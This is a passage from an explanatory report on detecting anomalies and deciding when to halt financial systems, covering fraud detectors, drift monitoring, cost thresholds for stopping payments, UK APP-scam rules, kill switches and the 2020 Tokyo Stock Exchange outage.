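| Random choice | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Isolation forest | 4 | 3 | 4 | 11 | 8 |
| Autoencoder | 38 | 22 | 23 | 98 | 2 |
| Nearest neighbour | 40 | 29 | 42 | 34 | 17 |
| Trained on answers | 40 | 56 | 97 | 99 | 83 |

The isolation forest did little better than chance on the three smaller ledgers. Of the autoencoder's 98 hits on the largest ledger, on average at least 95.8 were postings to an account that the company had never used before, so an embezzler who used existing accounts would have been unlikely to appear on the list. These detectors find rare entries, which are often legitimate. On the public ledger, nearly all of the autoencoder's top 100 were legitimate entries that involved rarely used accounts.

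The public ledger also contained 20 payments that had been matched to the wrong kind of transaction. No unsupervised detector ranked more than one of them in its top 1,000 entries, and the model trained on labelled entries found none. When Gronewald and colleagues compared each such entry with the original it referred to, all 20 appeared in the top 1,000. They devised this check after seeing the detectors fail, which gave it an unfair advantage. Still, the result suggests that a firm should reconcile related records before buying a more sophisticated model, because the detectors scored each row separately and the errors lay in the links between rows.

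Fraud in card payments is also difficult to detect. *SilIF* (2026) reports that, on a public card-fraud dataset from the IEEE Computational Intelligence Society, an isolation forest rated a random fraud as more anomalous than a random honest payment 72 per cent of the time. Averaged over different detection levels, only about 13 per cent of flagged payments were fraudulent. That may be good enough for choosing which payments to review, but it is a poor basis for halting a payment system.

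### A test with a guaranteed false-alarm rate

A published run length is reliable only if normal data follow the assumed distribution. A conformal test martingale does not require this assumption. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a gambler who starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the data have changed.

For each new observation, the software calculates a score, such as the gap between a model's forecast and the outcome. It then works out p, the share of observations so far that are at least as unusual, breaking ties at random. A simple bet on unusual observations multiplies the capital by 1.5 − p each time. If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the average multiplier is 1 and the bet is fair. A p of 0.05 raises the capital by 45 per cent, and a p of 0.9 cuts it by 40 per cent. If the data change and p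 stays near 0.05, the capital grows more than a hundredfold in 13 observations.

By Ville's inequality, the chance that a fair gambler's capital ever reaches c is at most 1/c. An alert at 100 therefore has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever being false, however long the test runs, whereas a CUSUM is certain to raise a false alarm eventually. *Betting on Moments* (2026) suggests that an alert at 100 could trigger retraining of the model. The guarantee weakens as a firm adds tests. With three running at once, the chance that any of them ever raises a false alarm is at most 3 per cent.

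The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the observations is equally likely, as in a shuffled deck. Financial data seldom meet this condition. Volatile minutes come in clusters, and card spending rises before Christmas. The test can then correctly report that the data are not exchangeable when nothing is broken, which the firm would experience as a false alarm. Testing forecast errors instead of raw data helps if the forecasts account for these patterns. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) adds that a model that keeps adapting while in use can itself break exchangeability if it also produces the scores.

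The guarantee does not cover how quickly a change is detected either. When Vovk and colleagues trained models on white wines and then switched to red ones, the median delay ranged from 29 to 720 wines, depending on how they scored each wine. The gambler also loses money while nothing is wrong and has to win it back after a change. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) show in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* that the delay can grow in proportion to the time before the change, so a system that has run well for two years could take far longer to raise an alert than a new one. Their remedy starts a new bet at every observation and combines the results. In one simulation, this detected the change up to about 350 times faster. They also prove that, if observations are independent, a version of the method matches the best achievable delay for late changes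 without knowing the distribution of the data before or after the change.

### When outcomes arrive months late

Drift is a change in the data or in what the data predict. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, by Tan, Shih and colleagues at American Express (2025), distinguishes virtual drift from real drift. In virtual drift, the mix of inputs changes, but the same inputs still lead to the same outcomes. A lender might attract younger applicants who default as often as its model predicts. In real drift, the same inputs lead to different outcomes, for example when the main employer in a town starts cutting jobs and applicants with the same salary and payment history default more often.

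Lenders commonly monitor drift with the Population Stability Index (PSI), which compares the share of cases in each band of a score or input with the share in a reference period:

PSI = sum over bands of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Suppose 20 per cent of applicants used to have low scores, 50 per cent medium and 30 per cent high, and the shares are now 40, 45 and 15 per cent. The PSI is about 0.25. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) gives 0.2 as the typical threshold for a significant shift, so this change would raise an alert. The shift could still be harmless, for example if an advertising campaign had attracted weaker applicants and the model scored them correctly.

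Real drift, a change in the link between inputs and outcomes, does not by itself change the PSI. Solozobov (2026) tested this in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, using 1.37 million loans from the US platform Lending Club, covering 11 years. Altering the inputs raised their PSI by up to 1.84, but when he altered only the link between inputs and outcomes, all four of his monitors showed exactly zero change in every period. This was necessarily so because the monitors used only the inputs and the model's responses to them. Steady readings from such monitors are therefore no evidence that a credit model still works.

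A lender needs outcomes to detect real drift, and Solozobov says these take 12 to 36 months to arrive for consumer credit and 30 to 180 days for fraud. A lender that makes 1,000 loans a month and waits a year for outcomes will have made 12,000 more loans before it can fully judge the first batch. Running a CUSUM on default rates doesn't shorten this wait, because it needs the same outcomes.

A lender doesn't learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and a card issuer may never learn whether a payment it declined was legitimate. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) explains that delays and gaps in outcome data bias a model's measured performance if they are related to the model's decisions or to the outcomes, and otherwise only make it out of date. A lender can reduce the bias by approving a small random sample of applicants it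 would normally reject, although it will lose money on some of them.

Other signals arrive sooner but are less reliable. A missed first payment is an early sign of default. A firm can also run two different models and watch how often they disagree, but this fails if both deteriorate in the same way. Some software estimates a model's accuracy from its confidence scores, but *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* warns that these estimates are usually too optimistic under real drift.

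### Slow anomalies that become the new normal

Many detectors continually update their baseline so that ordinary growth doesn't trigger alerts, but this also lets a slow enough anomaly become part of the baseline. Suppose a payment firm's fraud losses average $100,000 a day, with a standard deviation of $10,000, and begin rising by $1,000 a day. A detector compares each day's losses with the average of the previous 20 days. Leaving aside random variation, the gap never exceeds $10,500, or about one standard deviation, so a three-standard-deviation rule raises no alert, even after 100 days, when daily losses have doubled. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) detector with a fixed baseline, k = 0.5 and h = 5 would raise an alert on day 15, when losses were $115,000.

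Conformal tests have the same weakness because they rank each observation against all earlier ones, including those after the change. In some of the wine experiments, the capital stopped growing once the earlier data included enough red wines that new ones no longer stood out. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove a related impossibility result for changes that come early, when there is little normal data to compare against. An exchange pause triggered by price falls from a moving reference price can also miss a slow decline.

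A fixed baseline has the opposite problem. Solozobov compared all his loans with one early reference period, and in later years natural drift alone pushed his combined warning score to its maximum. A reasonable compromise is to use a moving baseline to detect sudden faults and a fixed one to detect slow ones, and to let only a person reset the fixed one. The person should first find out why the numbers have changed, or the reset will make the anomaly part of the baseline in one step.

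### Adversaries who adapt

Fraudsters, unlike software faults, try to avoid detection. They can make small payments to learn which ones the issuer declines, and then stay just below the threshold. Suppose the payment firm runs a daily CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 4, and a thief takes $2,500 a day, a quarter of a standard deviation. According to published run lengths, the average time to an alert falls from 168 days to 74. By then the thief has about $185,000, and staff used to false alarms might well dismiss the alert.

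Retraining on confirmed fraud does little to help a detector find new kinds of fraud, because staff confirm mainly the kinds it already finds. Gronewald and colleagues simulated this on the public ledger by feeding an auditor's findings back into the model. The number of anomalies among the 100 items reviewed rose from 40 to 68, but the number of kinds found rose only from 2.7 to 3.0 out of eight. A fraudster using one of the other five kinds would have benefited from the extra attention to these three.

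Dai and colleagues recommend testing a system in advance against the most damaging changes the designer considers plausible, using past periods of stress as a guide to their size. This is worthwhile, but a fraudster may use a method the designer did not consider. Random checks do not depend on guessing the method. If a firm thoroughly investigates 1 per cent of payments at random, a fraudster who makes 300 fraudulent payments has about a 95 per cent chance of having at least one investigated.

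## Choosing between false halts and missed anomalies

Run lengths show how a detector trades false alarms against delay, but a firm choosing a threshold also needs to know what each error costs. Payments provide useful evidence on those costs because banks process billions of them and UK law changed the cost of both errors in October 2024.

### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that something is wrong, C_f the cost of a false halt and C_m the cost of a missed anomaly. A system that halts wastes C_f if nothing is wrong, which has probability 1 − p. A system that carries on loses C_m if something is wrong, which has probability p. Halting therefore has the lower expected cost when

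p × C_m > (1 − p) × C_f

which rearranges to

p > C_f ÷ (C_f + C_m)

Suppose that stopping an honest payment costs a bank $5 in staff time and lost goodwill, and that missing a fraudulent one costs it $95. The bank should then stop any payment whose probability of fraud is above 5 ÷ (5 + 95), or 5 per cent. It should stop even a payment that is 94 per cent likely to be honest, because a missed fraud costs 19 times as much as a false halt.

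Mistakes close to the threshold cost little. If the bank stops a payment with a 4 per cent chance of fraud, its expected cost is $4.80, compared with $3.80 if it lets the payment through. Rough estimates of C_f and C_m are therefore often good enough. But a bank that stops payments with a 0.1 per cent chance of fraud spends about $5 each time to avoid an expected loss of less than 10 cents.

The rule assumes that a correct halt costs nothing and prevents all the harm, which is rarely true. C_m should therefore include only the harm that the halt would prevent. If one in five scam victims sends the money through another bank after the first bank stops the payment, a correct halt saves $76 on average instead of $95, and the threshold rises to 6.2 per cent.

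### The effect of a low base rate

Suppose a bank processes 1,000,000 payments, of which 0.1 per cent are fraudulent. Its detector catches 90 per cent of the frauds and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the honest payments.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

About 8 per cent of flagged payments are fraudulent. If a false halt costs $5 and a missed fraud costs $95, stopping every flagged payment is worthwhile, because 8 per cent is above the break-even threshold of 5 per cent. False halts cost $49,950 and missed frauds $9,500, for a total of $59,450, compared with $95,000 if the bank let every payment through. If fraud were half as common, only 4.3 per cent of flagged payments would be fraudulent, and the bank would save money by switching the detector off.

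Some real base rates are much lower than 0.1 per cent. In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, a criminal tricks someone into sending money. For every million transactions customers made in 2022, the app-based bank Monzo had 141 reported APP frauds and Danske Bank had 39, according to the trade outlet FF News. With the detector above, about one flag in 80 would be a real scam at Monzo and one in 290 at Danske Bank. For stopping the flagged payments to be worthwhile, a missed scam would have to cost more than 79 times as much as a false halt at Monzo and more than 285 times as much at Danske Bank.

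The threshold should also depend on the amount at risk. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the UK's Payment Systems Regulator, cites industry figures for 2025. Almost half a million scams used Faster Payments, the UK's near-instant transfer system, and took £460.9 million, an average of just over £920 each. Fewer than 200 used CHAPS, the system for large, urgent payments, but they averaged more than £88,000. If a false halt costs £5, the threshold is about 0.5 per cent for the average Faster Payments scam and 0.006 per cent for the average CHAPS scam. But wrongly stopping a large, urgent payment probably costs far more than £5. If it costs £500, the CHAPS threshold rises to about 0.6 per cent, close to the Faster Payments threshold.

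### Counting the two errors

Official and industry bodies measure missed fraud in some detail. UK losses from all kinds of payment fraud totalled £1.3 billion in 2025, according to the same evaluation. The Payments Association (2026) cites a December 2025 report by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, which put fraudulent credit transfers at €2.5 billion and losses from credit transfer fraud at €2.2 billion.

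Legitimate payments that banks stop are much harder to count. Companies that sell fraud software publish estimates, but they have an interest in making the problem look large. Frontier Economics interviewed and surveyed payment firms, and several said they were holding or freezing more payments than before. But the firms did not supply comparable data on how many payments they held, how many holds were false alarms or how many legitimate payments they delayed. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which handles customers' disputes with financial firms, reported relatively few complaints about delays. That is weak evidence, since most people who wait a day for a payment probably don't complain to an ombudsman.

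Before the UK let banks delay suspicious payments for longer, the Treasury estimated how many payments would raise a potential fraud alert. The Regulatory Policy Committee, which reviews such estimates, reported a range of 2.7 million to 16.4 million payments, or 0.04 to 0.24 per cent of the total, in *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024). An earlier estimate was 16 million to 27 million because of a spreadsheet error. Frontier's data show about 40,000 scam payments a month in 2023, or 480,000 a year. If the Treasury's range is also annual, 3 to 18 per cent of the alerts would be for actual scams, even if every scam payment raised one.

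Better data may come from the Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), which asks firms to record why they delayed each payment, for how long, and whether they eventually completed or refused it. These records will give only an approximate false-halt rate, because a firm may complete a payment to a scammer when the customer insists, or refuse a legitimate one.

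### Why a cheap halt justifies a low threshold

A bank can release a held payment within minutes, but it rarely recovers money that has reached a scammer. In the first year of the UK's reimbursement rule, sending firms recovered 16 per cent of the value of reimbursable claims, according to Frontier Economics. Holding a payment briefly is therefore worthwhile at a much lower probability of fraud than refusing it or freezing the account.

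Suppose a broker suspects a trading fault that would cost it $1 million. If nothing is wrong, pausing one strategy for ten seconds costs $100, pausing the whole order router for ten minutes costs $20,000, and ending trading for the day costs $1 million. If each would prevent the full loss, pausing the strategy is worthwhile when the probability of a fault exceeds 0.01 per cent, pausing the router when it exceeds 2 per cent, and ending trading when it exceeds 50 per cent.

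Making a halt narrow and reversible reduces C_f, and making it take effect quickly increases the harm it prevents, so all three changes lower the threshold. But a narrow halt may miss the fault. If the broker has only a one-in-ten chance of pausing the faulty strategy, the pause prevents $100,000 of expected loss and its threshold rises to 0.1 per cent. Some halts are also less reversible than they look, because an order that the broker cancels and resends may lose its place in the exchange's queue. That cost recurs with every false halt.

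### What the simple rule omits

A missed anomaly can cost more the longer it goes unnoticed. UK Finance, the trade association for UK banks, says that romance-scam victims can make an average of 9.7 payments before they realise what has happened. If each payment is £500, stopping the scam at the first payment saves about £4,850, and stopping it at the last saves £500. If a false halt costs £5, halting is worthwhile when the probability of a scam is above about 0.1 per cent at the first payment and 1 per cent at the last. A bank that judges every payment separately will therefore be too lenient with the early ones, when it also has the least evidence.

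For a trading program, C_m depends on how soon something else would catch the fault. Suppose a faulty program loses $1,000 a minute and a false halt costs $2,000. If the next check is an hour away, a miss costs $60,000 and the halting threshold is about 3 per cent. If an independent monitor would catch the fault within five minutes, a miss costs at most $5,000 and the threshold is about 29 per cent or higher. A good second monitor lets the firm make its first detector less sensitive.

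An average loss can also be misleading. Dai and colleagues call expected performance a weak guide in high-stakes settings because improbable conditions can account for most of the harm. Suppose a missed anomaly usually costs $95 but costs $5 million once in 10,000 times. The true average is about $595, which lowers the threshold for halting from 5 per cent to 0.8 per cent. A firm that has seen 1,000 misses has a 90 per cent chance of never having seen the large loss, so a threshold based on its records will probably be too high. If the large loss would bankrupt the firm, even the correct average understates the harm. A hard limit helps by capping the loss from a single miss.

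The rule also works only if p is a real probability. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 5 per cent of the payments it scores at 5 per cent turn out to be fraudulent. But because fraud is rare, developers often train models on samples with extra frauds added. If half the training sample is fraudulent, a score of 90 per cent means the odds of fraud are 9 to 1 in that sample. If only 0.1 per cent of live payments are fraudulent, the odds for a live payment with the same score are 999 times lower. The probability of fraud is then about 0.9 per cent, so a bank with a 5 per cent threshold should let the payment through.

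Checking calibration takes time because victims report scams late. For investment scams, the average delay may be as long as 18 months, according to data the claims company Refundee gave Frontier on 594 cases. A bank that measures its model against this year's reports will therefore underestimate this year's investment fraud.

The rule also does not specify whose costs to count. A bank will naturally count its own, but false halts and missed anomalies both impose costs on customers too.

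### How UK law changed both costs

Since 7 October 2024, UK payment firms have had to reimburse eligible victims of APP scams, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. The sending firm may deduct up to £100, and it can refuse a claim if the customer was not careful enough. It can do neither if the customer's vulnerability materially affected their ability to protect themselves. Previously, receiving firms generally paid nothing, and many major banks followed a voluntary code. In 2023 the code's members reimbursed 68 per cent of the money their customers lost to these scams, and other firms reimbursed 17 per cent.

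The table applies the cost rule to a £1,000 scam, assuming a false halt costs £5. It first uses the average reimbursement rates for 2023, then an eligible claim without the £100 deduction.

| | Cost of a miss before | Threshold before | Cost of a miss after | Threshold after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending firm outside the code | £170 | 2.9% | £500 | 1.0% |
| Sending firm in the code | £680 | 0.7% | £500 | 1.0% |
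| Receiving firm | £0 | Never stop | £500 | 1.0% |
| Customer and firms together | £1,000 | 0.5% | £1,000 | 0.5% |

On these figures, the rule gave receiving firms and firms outside the code a strong reason to stop more payments. It slightly weakened the incentive for sending firms in the code, which could now pass on half the cost. Because each firm pays only half, its threshold is still twice the level that would minimise the total cost. However, each payment now has to pass two firms that both have a reason to check it.

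The firms' behavior mostly fits this calculation. Those outside the code were more likely to report major new investment, and the code most clearly affected its members' controls over incoming money. One firm outside the code told Frontier Economics that its projected losses had prompted a review led by its chief executive. The firm then built new fraud models and a system to hold and release risky payments, and its losses were about half what it had forecast. But the code's members did not describe weakening their controls over outgoing money. Several firms said that preventing fraud also saves them the cost of handling claims, which the table leaves out.

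The exceptions leave other gaps in firms' incentives. A firm that deducts the full £100 owes nothing on a £90 scam. Compulsory reimbursement is also capped at £85,000, so a firm owes nothing extra when a customer loses more than that. This gap is small so far, because the cap covers more than 95 per cent of the value of reimbursable scams. Victims must also report a scam within 13 months. If investment-scam victims take 18 months on average to report, firms may owe nothing on many of the largest losses.

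Since 30 October 2024, HM Treasury's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) has let firms hold a suspicious payment until the end of the fourth business day, rather than the next business day. To do so, they must have reasonable grounds by the end of the first business day to suspect that someone other than the payer has committed fraud. They may use the extra time only to contact the payer or others who can help them decide whether to complete the payment, and they must tell the payer about the delay and the reasons for it. They must also cover any interest and charges that the delay causes, whether the halt was false or the payment was a scam.

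This made a long hold cheaper for the bank but not for the customer. The Financial Conduct Authority says the bank's liability excludes wider losses, such as a missed investment. If a customer is moving £20,000 to buy shares and the shares rise 3 per cent during the delay, the customer misses a £600 gain and the bank owes none of it. Larger businesses can agree with their bank to opt out of the new delays, which makes sense for a company that has to pay wages on a fixed day.

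The legal test also differs from the cost rule. Reasonable grounds require facts, not speculation, and an unusual payment is only a reason to enquire further. The guidance gives no percentage for how likely fraud must be. Under the cost rule, weaker evidence is enough when more money is at risk, but the legal test does not expressly allow this. A bank may therefore have good financial reasons to hold an £80,000 payment with a 1 per cent chance of fraud but lack the legal grounds to hold it for four days. In practice, the bank can still hold the payment briefly on weak evidence while it makes enquiries within the ordinary time limit.

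The Treasury valued the delay law at £87.7 million, made up of £86.3 million that firms would save on reimbursements and £1.4 million that victims would save on deductions. The total includes no cost for delaying honest payments. The RPC accepted the estimate but rated the plan for monitoring the law's effects as weak. Some respondents to the Financial Conduct Authority's consultation wanted compulsory monitoring. UK Finance had argued against a fixed limit on the share of payments that firms may delay, because firms with better fraud data might at first find more payments that need checking. That is a fair objection to a cap, but also a good reason to publish the share of payments delayed.

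### What happened to fraud

Frontier Economics estimated that the monthly value of APP scams over Faster Payments was about 21 per cent lower in the year after the reimbursement rule began than in 2023, a reduction equivalent to £73 million a year. The share of losses that firms reimbursed rose from 54 to 65 per cent. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) gives a figure of 88 per cent for the 18 months to March 2026, but this excludes claims that firms judged ineligible.

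Firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on preventing fraud, handling claims and related work. Subtracting this from the £73 million leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. Reimbursements do not affect this figure because they only move losses from victims to firms.

The estimate is less favourable if criminals responded by changing their methods. Losses from international APP scams, which the rule does not cover, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rule caused all of that increase, and if scams that take longer to surface fell as much as the others, the net result is between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain. Losses from scams involving payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, which are also outside the rule, rose from about £59 million to £153 million, though the growth of cryptocurrency probably explains part of that. The range includes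 no separate cost for this increase, but the data behind the £73 million fall already cover many of these scams. Frontier still thinks the true net benefit is probably positive, because it expects that fraud would have grown without the rule.

None of these figures includes the cost of false halts. If the new controls wrongly held an extra 800,000 payments a year, and each hold cost the customer £10 in time and trouble, the £8 million gain would disappear. The figures also leave out the distress that people avoided by not being scammed, which could easily be worth more. Frontier estimated 34,800 fewer scams a year, and 85 per cent of victims in a survey reported lasting effects.

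It is also unclear how much of the fall the reimbursement rule caused. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Fighting authorised push payment fraud* (2023) had forecast the policy's effects by comparing it with a scenario without it. Frontier had no such comparison because the rule applied to all firms at once. Fraud fell most at firms where it had been highest, which fits the theory but could also reflect weaker firms catching up. The delay law took effect three weeks later and the evaluation did not cover it, so the effects of raising C_m and lowering C_f are hard to separate.

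UK Finance objects that the evaluation undercounts romance and investment scams, which surface slowly and are increasing in UK Finance's own figures. Frontier dates each scam by when it happened, while UK Finance dates it by when the firm closed the claim. Frontier's method is better for judging a new rule, because many claims that firms closed in 2025 concerned older scams. But its estimate of the fall covers only scams that victims reported within six months, so it does not measure whether scams reported later also declined.

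Frontier found no evidence that compulsory reimbursement had made customers careless, which would have raised the base rate. Firms rejected only about 3 per cent of claims by value for lack of care, although some said the standard was hard to apply. In January 2025 only 24 per cent of consumers knew about the rule, so carelessness could still increase as more people learn of it. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a consultation on changes for December 2026 and a decision for May 2027.

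### Slow, restrict or stop

Firms have options between stopping and doing nothing. A bank can slow a payment or restrict what an account may do, as well as stop the account completely. Some firms told Frontier that they had replaced simple limits on payment value with responses that depended on the type of scam, the amount and the customer's risk.

Each step up should satisfy its own cost rule. A bank should choose a stronger response when p exceeds

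extra cost if nothing is wrong ÷ (extra cost if nothing is wrong + extra loss prevented)

In this invented example, a missed fraud costs $1,000.

| Response | Cost if nothing is wrong | Share of loss prevented | Cheapest when p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | $0 | 0% | Below 0.3% |
| Slow: warn the customer and hold the payment for an hour | $1 | 30% | 0.3% to 2.2% |
| Restrict: block new payees and cap transfers | $10 | 70% | 2.2% to 26% |
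| Stop: freeze the account | $100 | 95% | Above 26% |

If the bank could only freeze accounts or do nothing, it would freeze an account only when the chance of fraud was above 9.5 per cent. The 10,890 flagged payments in the earlier example have about an 8 per cent chance of being fraudulent, so it would let them all through and lose $900,000. Restricting the accounts instead reduces the total cost to about $370,000.

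Tiers therefore make the trade-off less harmful, but they don't remove it. The bank still restricts 9,990 honest customers, and the criminals still take $270,000 from the flagged payments. Each boundary between tiers also creates new errors, because the bank may freeze an account it should only have restricted, or the reverse.

Slowing a payment also gives the bank time to gather evidence, a benefit the table omits. Suppose the bank calls the customers behind all 10,890 flagged payments and clears 90 per cent of the honest ones but also, wrongly, 10 per cent of the frauds. That leaves 999 honest payments and 810 frauds under suspicion. The probability of fraud is now 45 per cent, high enough to justify a freeze. The bank avoids most of the false halts while missing only 90 more frauds. The calls will work less well if a scammer has coached the victim, and firms told Frontier that their specialist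 teams often had to break the scammer's "spell".

Mild responses become less effective if a bank overuses them. Grant Thornton's *Mitigating APP fraud through behavioural economics* warns that frequent alerts can cause fatigue and have less effect when a real scam occurs. One participant in Frontier's research described payments that took customers through six to 16 screens. If overuse means a warning prevents 5 per cent of the loss instead of 30 per cent, the threshold for warning someone rises from 0.3 to 2 per cent. The bank should therefore count each warning's effect on later warnings, even if the warning itself seems to cost little.

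Tiers can also concentrate the burden on certain people. One firm told Frontier Economics that it focused its checks on vulnerable customers, including elderly people with large balances who were not used to technology. This is efficient because they have a lot to lose, but the same honest people may face repeated delays. Frontier also heard from a consumer organisation about a woman with very limited mobility who relied heavily on online banking. A frozen account would harm her far more than it would the average customer, on whom a bank might base its threshold. Where possible, a bank should estimate C_f separately for such customers and offer them another way to pay.

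Gradual escalation can be dangerous for fast trading systems. Suppose Knight's rules had slowed its router for 30 seconds and restricted it for another 30 before stopping it. If neither step had reduced its trading, the router would have built up about $150 million of positions in that minute at its average rate. Firms should therefore trigger the strongest halt immediately after a severe reading and reserve gradual escalation for weak signals and slow losses.

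## Stopping safely and starting again

Even a quick halt can leave a firm exposed, so designers have to decide in advance what will happen to outstanding orders, queued payments and open positions. They also have to plan the restart, which can be harder than stopping.

### Choosing a safe state

In the simplest safe state, the system refuses new actions and leaves everything else alone. This is enough when only new decisions can cause harm. A lender whose scoring model starts approving too many applicants can stop approving loans without affecting existing borrowers. But a halt can also block an action that would have protected someone. Suppose a customer has borrowed against shares that are falling in price. If the halted system refuses her repayment, it may sell her shares as soon as it restarts, because the collateral no longer covers the loan.

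Cancelling pending actions removes orders that nobody is controlling. If a market maker has 500 quotes of 1,000 shares each in the market when its price feed freezes, and each price is 5 cents out of date, faster traders can take $25,000 from it. But cancelling does harm when the pending order protected the firm. Suppose a firm holds 10,000 shares and has an order to sell them if the price falls to $48. If a kill switch removes that order and the price drops to $40, the firm loses up to $80,000 more than it planned. Cancelling a payroll file an hour before payday is also worse than holding it while someone checks it.

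Closing positions goes further and leaves the firm with nothing at risk. It suits a small position in a busy market, especially if nobody will be watching overnight. Closing a large position can cost more than the risk it removes. A firm that sells $40 million of a thinly traded share within minutes, and pushes its average price down by 5 per cent, takes a certain loss of $2 million to avoid one that might never have happened. When many firms sell at once, they can also drive the price down further, as stop-loss selling did in one simulation of market crashes. If the fault is in the firm's position records, closing out creates new positions, since software that wrongly records a holding of 10,000 shares will sell shares the firm doesn't own.

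A system can instead accept only actions that reduce risk. This would let the trader in the first section, whose kill switch went off between buying shares and selling futures, complete the hedge, but only if the software looks at both markets together. A check on futures alone would treat the hedge as a new bet and block it. The software also has to count unfilled orders. If a firm owns 1,000 shares and a looping program sends three orders to sell 1,000, each order reduces risk on its own, but together they leave the firm 2,000 shares short.

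The last option is to keep operating under a simpler rule. Card networks do this through stand-in authorisation. Normally the network passes each purchase to the bank that issued the card, which approves or declines it. If the bank does not answer within a set time, the network decides on the bank's behalf, using rules the bank chose in advance. The rules might cap the size of a purchase and the total per card per day, and block cards the bank has reported stolen. The network later sends the bank a record of its decisions so the bank can update customers' accounts.

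Suppose a bank's computers fail on a Saturday and the card network approves $12 million of purchases under stand-in rules. If 0.2 per cent of that is fraudulent, the bank loses $24,000, but its customers can still buy food and petrol. The network may not know how much money is in an account or what the bank's fraud model would have said. If thieves learn of the outage and the fraud rate rises tenfold, the bank loses $240,000. The rules also protect less if the list of stolen cards is out of date.

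How much trading a firm halts should depend on what has failed. If it distrusts its trading model but trusts its position records, it can still allow orders that reduce risk. If it distrusts the records, it should stop all automatic trading and have people work out what it owns.

### How a kill switch works

A kill switch should first block new orders at the gateway and then cancel the ones already in the market. If it cancelled first, a faulty program could replace orders as fast as the switch removed them. The firm then waits for each exchange to confirm the cancellations, because other traders can still fill an order while the cancellation is on its way. If a firm has $10 million of orders waiting and 3 per cent of them fill in that time, it acquires $300,000 of positions after triggering the switch. Until the confirmations arrive, the firm should treat every order as possibly filled.

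With cancel-on-disconnect, the exchange cancels a firm's orders if the connection fails. It detects the failure when several heartbeats, short messages that show the link is working, do not arrive. Waiting longer before cancelling reduces the risk that a brief network fault will remove good orders, but it also leaves bad orders unattended for longer. Cancel-on-disconnect does not protect against a faulty program with a healthy connection, because the heartbeats keep arriving.

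Article 12 of RTS 6 requires a firm to be able to cancel immediately, as an emergency measure, any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all of the trading venues it uses. This kill function covers orders from individual traders, trading desks and clients. The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, which it needs to know to cancel one strategy's orders and leave the rest. Compliance staff must at all times either have direct access to the kill function or be able to reach someone who does. The article does not specify what firms should do with positions they already hold.

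The kill switch can stop one strategy, one account or the whole firm. Stopping a single strategy disrupts healthy business least, but staff have to know which strategy is at fault. If they can't tell within seconds, they should stop everything and then restart the healthy strategies one at a time. Stopping an account is a rough compromise because several strategies may share it, and one may be hedging another.

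Traders, risk managers, brokers, exchanges and monitoring software may each have a switch to stop the system, but it is of little use if the person holding it isn't sure they are allowed to use it. Perez had two language models classify 1,213 incidents of harm from AI, and found no stop in roughly 80 per cent of them. Where someone could have stopped an economic harm but didn't, they mostly lacked legal or institutional authority, while in incidents involving AI agents they mostly lacked the technical means. The incidents range well beyond finance, but the finding about authority fits Knight, whose staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

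### Tokyo: a stop command that needed the broken part

On 1 October 2020, a broken memory card closed the Tokyo Stock Exchange for the whole day. Four outside directors of its parent company, Japan Exchange Group, reconstructed the failure in the group's *Investigation Report* (2020).

The card was in one of two shared disk devices. If one device failed, TSE's specification required the other to take over within 30 seconds. The backup could take over immediately when it received a distress message from the failing device, or 15 seconds after that device's heartbeats stopped. TSE's system had the immediate takeover switched off. The manual from its supplier, Fujitsu, said the 15-second takeover would still work. This was true of an older model, but on the newer one, a distress message that arrived before the heartbeats stopped disabled the 15-second takeover too. TSE and Fujitsu had tested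 the backup by cutting off the heartbeats, but never by causing a failure that sends a distress message.

The first error messages appeared at 07:04. TSE began taking orders at 08:00 as usual, and at 08:36 it announced that trading would not open at 09:00. Staff then found that they could not carry out the decision. TSE had commands for suspending trading and for suspending the market, and an emergency command in case both failed, but all three depended on the failed disk. At 08:54 staff cut the network link to the brokers instead.

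This kept new orders out but did not stop the trading system. At 09:00 it matched the orders it had already accepted, and for about a minute it published the resulting trades. TSE declared those trades invalid at 09:11. At 09:26 staff finally forced the backup disk to take over.

The exchange still could not reopen. If it reconnected the brokers, the system would send them confirmations of the invalid trades, and those trades would already have moved the day's reference prices. A reboot would erase both trades and orders without sending the expiry notices that brokers' systems normally needed before resending an order. The brokers that said they could cope with a reboot were all foreign firms and made up about 38 per cent of trading value, while TSE's contingency plan called for 50 per cent. Nobody had tried reopening after a reboot, even in a test environment. At 11:45 TSE announced that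 the market would stay shut for the day.

The directors thought that refusing orders from 08:00 would probably have limited the damage, but they found TSE's decision to accept them reasonable given what staff knew. They criticized the preparation more strongly, saying that too much emphasis on the system's slogan, "Never Stop", had led staff to treat the 08:00 and 09:00 starting times as absolute. The directors relied on the company's own account, but Japan's financial regulator inspected the exchange and also found inadequate backup settings and resumption rules, according to Reuters' *Tokyo Stock Exchange CEO to resign over October system failure*.

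### Venus: one system stopped and another carried on

Venus is a lending platform that runs on smart contracts, programs that a blockchain executes automatically. Customers deposit one cryptocurrency as collateral and borrow others against it. In May 2022, LUNA, one of the currencies Venus accepted, was collapsing. Venus took LUNA's price from a feed run by Chainlink, a data provider.

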